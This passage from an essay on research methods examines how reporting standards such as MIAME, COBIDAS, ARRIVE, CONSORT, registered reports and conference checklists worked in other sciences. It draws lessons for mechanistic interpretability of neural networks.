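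## What reporting standards did in other sciences

Mechanistic interpretability has no established reporting standard whose effects anyone could measure, so both sides of the dispute look to older sciences. Most reporting standards in those sciences were introduced long after the techniques they cover came into use.

| Standard | Year | What it covers | Age of the technique at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
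| CONSORT | 1996 | Randomised clinical trials | About 50 years |
| MIAME | 2001 | Microarrays, which measure gene activity | About 10 years |
| ARRIVE | 2010 | Experiments on live animals | Centuries |
| Registered reports | 2013 | Mainly experiments in psychology | Over 100 years |
| COBIDAS | 2016 | Brain imaging by MRI | About 25 years |
| NeurIPS checklist | 2019 | Machine-learning papers | Decades |

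Mechanistic interpretability was named only in 2020, so MIAME is the closest match in timing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* also cites MIAME as one of the precedents for the value of guidelines.

### Six things to publish with a microarray

A microarray is a slide with thousands of spots, each carrying DNA that matches one gene. Researchers dye the genetic messages from a tissue sample and wash them over the slide, where they stick to the matching spots. The brightness of each spot gives an estimate of how active its gene is. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that the technique dates from the early 1990s and that serious worries about comparing its results arose in the early 2000s.

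Some of those worries concerned data processing. For example, a gene might have a brightness of 1,200 in diseased tissue and 300 in healthy tissue, which makes it look four times as active in the diseased tissue. But if the slide itself glows with a brightness of 200, subtracting this leaves 1,000 and 100, and the gene looks ten times as active. A reader who sees only the final ratio can't tell whether the slide's glow was subtracted.

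A group of microarray researchers founded a society in 1999 to standardise the field, and in 2001 its members published *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment* (MIAME). They had to decide how much information to ask for, since a database could keep the scanned images, a single ratio for each spot, or something in between. The left column below paraphrases MIAME's six most critical elements as NCBI's *GEO and MIAME* now lists them. NCBI is the American agency that runs GEO, the main public archive for such data. The right column gives the nearest equivalents for a circuit study.

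| MIAME asks for | Nearest equivalent in a circuit study |
|---|---|
| Raw data for each sample | Every component's score on every prompt |
| The processed data behind the conclusions | The final circuit and its averaged scores |
| Sample details and the factors that varied | The model version and the pairs of prompts |
| The design, including which sample gave which data | Which prompts served to find the circuit and which to test it |
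| The identity of each gene measured | The layer, head or feature behind each score |
| Laboratory and processing protocols | The code, patching method, metric and selection rule |

The fifth row is the hardest to apply to interpretability. Geneticists already had catalogues of genes that didn't depend on any one experiment. Attention heads have fixed addresses within a model, but a sparse autoencoder feature has one only within the autoencoder it came from, so researchers who report a feature would also have to release the autoencoder.

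MIAME contains no tests or thresholds, and a badly designed experiment can comply with it in full. That probably helped its adoption. *Nature*, *Cell* and *The Lancet* agreed to require it in 2002, a year after it was published. *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* (Oliver, 2003) announced that the journal *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would also make it mandatory, except for studies that used a microarray only to pick out a few genes and then studied those genes in depth. The editors saw the microarray in such a study as a first screen, which the later work would confirm or refute. Some interpretability researchers want a similar exemption for exploratory work, but the journal asked for the confirming experiments in the same paper.

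The journal was more lenient, for the time being, about placing data in a public archive. A year later, MIAME supporters Ball, Brazma and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories* that journals should now also make public deposit a condition of publication.

### Repeating eighteen published analyses

Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues (2009), in *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, tested how well MIAME had worked. They chose one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in 2005 and 2006 in *Nature Genetics*, the journal that had published MIAME, and two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce each one. The teams reproduced two in principle and six partly or with some discrepancies, but couldn't reproduce the other ten.

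The most common reason for failure was unavailable data. Where the results differed, it was mostly because researchers hadn't fully labelled the data or explained how they processed them. MIAME requires all of this, so most of the failures came from researchers not following the standard rather than from gaps in it. Ioannidis and colleagues recommended stricter enforcement.

The study cannot show whether MIAME improved anything, because nobody repeated the exercise on papers published before 2001. The sample was also small, with eighteen articles from one journal. And repeating an analysis on the original data is an easy test for a finding, since the biological conclusion could be wrong even if every number matches.

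Interpretability researchers would find missing data easier to replace. A biologist can't measure a tissue sample again once it has run out, but anyone with an open model, the prompts and the code can regenerate missing activations. A short list of inputs and settings could therefore serve much of the purpose of the large data files that MIAME required. With a closed model, the problem is worse than in biology because outsiders never had the weights and the company may withdraw the model.

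### From slides to sequencing

Sequencing machines, which read and count genetic messages directly rather than from spots on a slide, later replaced microarrays for most purposes. By then, according to *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, 2009), most scientific journals required MIAME and researchers had copied the idea for many other technologies. The society behind MIAME proposed a companion guideline for sequencing, called MINSEQE.

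Much of MIAME's original text could be adapted to sequencing by changing only the nouns. The list kept by the society behind MIAME, later named the FGED Society, includes the raw data "for each hybridisation", the step in which messages stick to the slide. NCBI's current list includes the raw data "for each assay", and gives both a microarray and a sequencing file format as examples. The society has since closed, but NCBI still applies the six elements on the society's list.

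Gaps in compliance also persisted after the technology changed. *Improving the completeness of public metadata accompanying omics studies* examined 29 gene-activity studies of sepsis, with 3,125 samples, and found that researchers had shared an average of 65% of nine facts about the patients, including age, sex, ancestry and whether they died. Not every omission breaks the standard, because MIAME requires only "essential" sample details and lets researchers decide which details are essential. Leaving that decision to researchers makes a standard easier to adopt across many kinds of study but harder to enforce.

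A disclosure rule also leaves authors free to choose which results to highlight. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* pooled six studies of the disease and reranked the genes. The original papers had named only four of its top-ranked genes directly, although many of the others were in their supplementary tables. MIAME and MINSEQE cover how researchers processed and filtered their data, but not which results to present. Circuit papers could have the same problem if they describe their search method fully but list only the ten best heads.

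Nobody seems to have measured whether MIAME discouraged exploration, but it didn't stop people from using microarrays. By about 2010, GEO held over 17,000 experiments and 400,000 samples, according to *Assessing the quality of annotations in asthma gene expression experiments*. The standard also came before researchers knew how far they could trust the instruments, which was possible because a reporting rule didn't depend on how reliable they were. A large consortium compared the main microarray platforms only in 2006, and found broad agreement between them.

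### Brain imaging before and after the salmon

Functional MRI (fMRI) estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen, and researchers have used it since the early 1990s. In 2000 the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* began requiring authors to deposit their scans in a common archive, but the attempt failed and the journal had dropped the rule by 2006. *Data management and sharing in neuroimaging* attributes the failure to the work of preparing such large datasets, the lack of incentives to share, and the lack of an agreed way to organise the files. An agreed layout, the Brain Imaging Data Structure, came out in 2016, at least a decade after the journal dropped its rule. *The brain imaging data structure, a format for organizing and describing outputs* explains that the layout used file formats existing software could already read and unified practices that most laboratories already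 had.

The dead-salmon experiment of 2009 drew attention to a different fault, the failure to correct for multiple tests. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, checked 388 papers published in 2017 and found uncorrected main results in 4.4%. Earlier surveys had put the share at 41%, 19% and 6%. Much of the apparent fall may come from the choice of journals, since the three earlier surveys covered overlapping years, mostly 2010 and 2011, and two of them looked only at leading journals.

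Progress was slower on a subtler rule about cluster analysis. Most fMRI researchers look for clusters by keeping every voxel (a small cube of brain) that passes a preliminary cut-off, grouping the neighbouring ones, and testing whether any group is larger than chance would produce. If the preliminary cut-off is too loose, the method yields far too many false positives, so several methodologists recommended p = 0.001 or stricter. Among the cluster studies in Yeung's survey, 71% of those using the SPM software met this recommendation, compared with 23% of those using FSL, whose default was 0.01. An earlier survey had found about 20% for FSL, so years of published advice had barely changed its users' practice. The test is slightly unfair because some of the 2017 papers must have been under way before the most prominent warnings appeared, but that problem affects SPM users equally.

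Authors can also cite a recommended number to justify using a different one. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* examined 225 papers that cited a well-known article on thresholds. Of these, 152 cited it to justify their own threshold, but only 30 of the 152 used its default recommended values. None of the 30 matched both the voxel size and the smoothing for which those values were calculated. Researchers would probably cite a proposed Jaccard index of 0.8 for circuits in the same way.

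The cut-off itself can also mislead readers. *Go Figure* (2025) shows that quite different brain maps can look identical once everything below the threshold is hidden. It recommends outlining the regions that pass and fading the others gradually instead of removing them. A circuit diagram that did the same would also show the edges that just missed selection.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

A committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping issued the field's general reporting guidelines in 2016. The guidelines, known by the committee's acronym, COBIDAS, cover seven areas, from experimental design to data sharing and reproducibility. They define basic terms, such as "run" and "session", and include a checklist for authors, which *Future Directions for Chemosensory Connectomes* describes as very practical.

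Evidence on compliance is thin. *Registered report*, an fMRI study, tried to follow COBIDAS as far as possible but did not adhere fully, which would have required extra work such as collecting participants' IQ scores. *Quality and denoising in real-time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* reviewed 128 recent studies in one branch of the field and concluded that many had probably failed to report some of the methods they used. Neither paper shows whether reporting had improved since 2016.

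Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), showed why full descriptions of analyses matter. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions and asked them to test nine predictions about particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On one prediction, 84% of the teams reported a significant effect, and on three others about 6% did. On the other five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended on which team's paper they read.

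Teams whose maps were very similar before the final threshold could still give opposite yes-or-no answers, much as two circuit searches with similar scores can return different edges. The teams also submitted those earlier maps, so other statisticians could reuse them. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, for example, combines the maps of 55 teams to see what they jointly support. The maps would not have been available for this if the teams had been required to submit only their yes-or-no answers.

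Researchers still don't know the root causes of this variation. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides results from 24 typical ways of analysing scans of 1,080 people so that others can investigate. Interpretability researchers have a large advantage because running another thousand prompts may take minutes, while scanning another thousand people takes years. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that they can build null baselines at will, which is possible in few other empirical sciences. Neuroscientists, for example, can't randomise the connections in a volunteer's brain and scan it again.

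### A randomised trial of a checklist

Unlike a survey, a randomised trial can separate the effect of a standard from everything else that changed in the meantime. Animal research has had such a trial. ARRIVE, published in 2010, is a checklist of what to report about experiments on live animals. Many journals endorsed it, with little visible improvement in reporting. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested whether asking authors to complete the checklist would improve reporting more than endorsement had.

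A trial randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2015 into two groups. For one half, the journal told authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page where they had addressed each item. It handled the other half as usual. Neither the authors nor the peer reviewers knew about the trial. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Trained assessors then scored these on about 100 questions without knowing which group each manuscript belonged to.

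| Share of accepted manuscripts reporting | Usual handling | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 ARRIVE items | 0% | 0% |
| Housing conditions such as food, light and temperature | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether they assigned animals at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| How they chose the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Whether assessors knew which treatment an animal had | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Which animals they excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
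| All four of the preceding safeguards | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Only the rise in reporting of housing conditions was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Hair and colleagues treated the rise for random assignment as exploratory and didn't test it, though it looks promising. The median manuscript complied with 39.5% of the relevant items when the journal had requested a checklist, and 36.8% when it hadn't. The request also increased the median time for a manuscript to reach an academic editor from 9 days to 13.

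Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could write "page 6" next to an item that page 6 didn't mention. The journal also processed 31 manuscripts whose authors never sent a checklist. So the trial shows that requesting a checklist does little by itself, but it didn't test what would happen if the journal checked the answers. It could also have missed moderate improvements, since Hair and colleagues chose its sample size to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the reporting of a single item.

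Some ARRIVE items were hard to apply. Two assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether the title named the species, with a kappa of 0.90. They agreed slightly less often than expected by chance on whether a paper stated the unit of analysis for at least one test. Lin and Liu's coders had similar trouble with assumptions in interpretability papers. Hair and colleagues recommend shorter lists and checking that different readers interpret a guideline the same way before it comes into use. The 2020 revision of ARRIVE puts ten essential items first.

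Interpretability resembles animal research more in its journal process than in the research itself. By the time researchers see a checklist for an animal study, the animals are usually dead, so it is too late to assign them at random. Housing conditions are easy to add because the laboratory can look them up. In a patching study, researchers could often run a missing control during review, so a checklist at submission is more likely to change the research itself, provided somebody reads the answers.

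### When editors check

The results were better at a group of *Nature* journals, where editors followed up on the journals' own checklist. In a before-and-after comparison that Malcolm Macleod also led, the share of animal studies reporting all four safeguards rose from none to about one in six, but barely changed at other journals over the same period. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the *Nature* journals changed several things at once. Hair and colleagues think the editors' involvement may explain why the results differed from those at *PLOS ONE*.

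Reviewers could also use the guidelines. In a trial at a Spanish medical journal, Erik Cobo and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned some manuscripts an extra review that checked for missing guideline items. Those manuscripts improved somewhat more than the others, but Cobo and colleagues described the effect as smaller than they had hoped and not definitively demonstrated.

CONSORT, the standard for reporting randomised clinical trials, has the longest record. Authors who follow it report how they generated the random sequence, how they hid it from the people enrolling patients, and what happened to every participant. A 2012 review by Lucy Turner and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, though the difference was statistically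 significant for only five.

Better journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, so endorsement may not have caused all of the difference between journals that endorse it and those that don't. It was also often unclear what a journal did after endorsing it. A complete report can also describe a poor trial, for instance by stating that nobody hid the random sequence from the staff enrolling patients. Such a report is still useful because a doctor can then discount the result.

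CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials, is weak evidence for adopting standards early in a field's development, because randomised trials had been in use for half a century when it was introduced and their purpose was settled. It also posed little risk to exploratory research, since randomised trials are confirmatory by design.

### Judging the plan before the result

For a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods for review before collecting data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. The format began at the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and has spread mainly through psychology and neuroscience.

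*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. A success rate of 96% is hard to believe, given how small many psychology studies are. But part of the gap could come from researchers choosing registered reports for claims they already doubt.

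Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers on 19 quality criteria. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19, with the largest differences in the rigour of methods and analysis. The differences in novelty and creativity, which critics feared the format would damage, were too small to distinguish from zero. This is the most direct evidence available on whether such rules discourage original work, and it is mildly reassuring. However, the registered reports came from researchers who chose the format, and people with an unplanned observation to report wouldn't have chosen it.

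Registration is harder to trust in interpretability because experiments are so easy to run. Psychologists need weeks to recruit participants, and scanners leave dated records, but someone with a downloaded model can run an experiment, see the result and register the prediction afterward. A registration would be more convincing if it committed researchers to testing a model that nobody had trained yet, such as one with the same design but a new random seed.

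### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

The closest institutional precedents come from the conferences where interpretability researchers already publish. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy that encouraged authors to share code without requiring it. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in the previous year to about three quarters. Code sharing was already becoming more common, so the checklist and policy don't account for the whole increase. A link to code also doesn't mean that the code reproduces the results.

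In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analysed 10,405 completed reproducibility checklists from language processing conferences. After the conferences introduced the checklist, more papers reported details such as training settings and summary statistics for results. Researchers promised to release code for only 46% of the submissions.

Submissions with more "yes" answers were also accepted more often. Careful researchers may both answer "yes" more often and write better papers. Or reviewers may have rewarded the answers themselves, in which case authors had a reason to say yes, and an advisory form was already affecting acceptance. The data can't separate the two explanations, but a conference could by hiding the answers from a random half of its reviewers.

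The questions in these checklists are mostly about data, code, computing and statistics. They apply to interpretability papers too, but an author can answer them all without saying whether a patch might have activated a dormant pathway.

### Psychology's complaint about testing too soon

Some psychologists think their field suffered from adopting the forms of a mature science. Paul Rozin, in *Social Psychology and Science* (2001), argued that social psychologists had copied hypothesis-testing experiments, which they took to be the method of the advanced sciences, and had neglected to describe the phenomena first. He wanted journals to value careful descriptions of human behavior and of how general it is, as biologists value description.

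Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues made a related case in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (2021). They thought psychology needed the reforms that followed its replication failures, but that the stricter procedures had exposed how often researchers weren't ready to test their hypotheses. A useful test needs clear concepts, valid measures, some idea of when the effect should occur, and other assumptions that link the theory to the prediction. If any of these is missing, a failed prediction isn't clear evidence against the theory.

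Suppose that a test relies on four such assumptions and that each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. So at least one is probably false, and researchers can blame it for a negative result. Registering the hypothesis in advance doesn't change these odds.

The same thing can happen in interpretability. If removing a supposed "deception" feature leaves a model as deceptive as before, the feature may have the wrong label, the prompts may not involve deception, or another part of the model may have taken over. Researchers would first have to describe when the feature is active across a wide range of text. They can do this far more easily than psychologists can observe people, so they have less excuse for skipping it.

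The critique is limited evidence for waiting, because it argues from examples and doesn't compare fields that formalised early with fields that formalised late. Experimental psychology was also more than a century old when Rozin wrote, and the description was still missing. The critics object to demanding hypothesis tests, which is different from asking researchers to state what they did. Anne Scheel and Daniël Lakens worked on both the comparison of registered reports and the 2021 critique, so they evidently saw no contradiction between studying the benefits of strict tests and warning against premature ones.

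### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Thermometer makers adopted standards before there was a theory of temperature, as the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The first instruments could show only that one thing was hotter than another. To create a numerical scale, makers needed fixed points, and they tried many, including the melting point of butter and the temperature of a deep cellar in Paris. They eventually settled on the freezing and boiling points of water.

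The boiling point of water was an unreliable reference for thermometers because it varies with the air pressure, the vessel and the air dissolved in the water. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended holding the thermometer in the steam above the water, where the reading was steadier, though nobody could fully explain why. This minimal practice worked, and people refined it as they learned more.

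A deeper problem was how to mark the degrees between the fixed points. Dividing the tube into equal parts assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms, and checking that requires a thermometer one already trusts. Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this in the eighteenth century by mixing equal weights of water at the freezing and boiling points. The mixture should be at 50 on a scale of 100, and mercury came closer to that than the other liquids he tried. But his test assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which he couldn't check independently either.

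In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers by requiring only that those of the same type agree when they measured the same thing. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass failed because they gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers did better. Regnault didn't need a theory of heat to run this test. When William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, began to connect temperature with such a theory in 1848, more than a century after Fahrenheit's scale, he could rely on precise measurements. The theory then helped to correct the instruments that had produced them.

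Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People adopt an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, and then correct it with what they have learned. Regnault's requirement resembles the stability tests for circuits and has the same weakness. It was good at eliminating bad instruments, but it couldn't show that an instrument was accurate, because a set of identical instruments can agree and all be wrong.

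Temperature was an easier target in some ways. People could feel roughly which of two things was hotter, so they would have noticed if a thermometer put ice above boiling water. They also had one quantity to measure, whereas interpretability researchers disagree about what the parts of a network are. Chang's example is a success seen in hindsight, and people are less likely to write books about early standards that led nowhere. Interpretability's closest equivalent to fixed points is the small set of networks whose circuits people built deliberately, and a method that reads those correctly may still misread a large language model.
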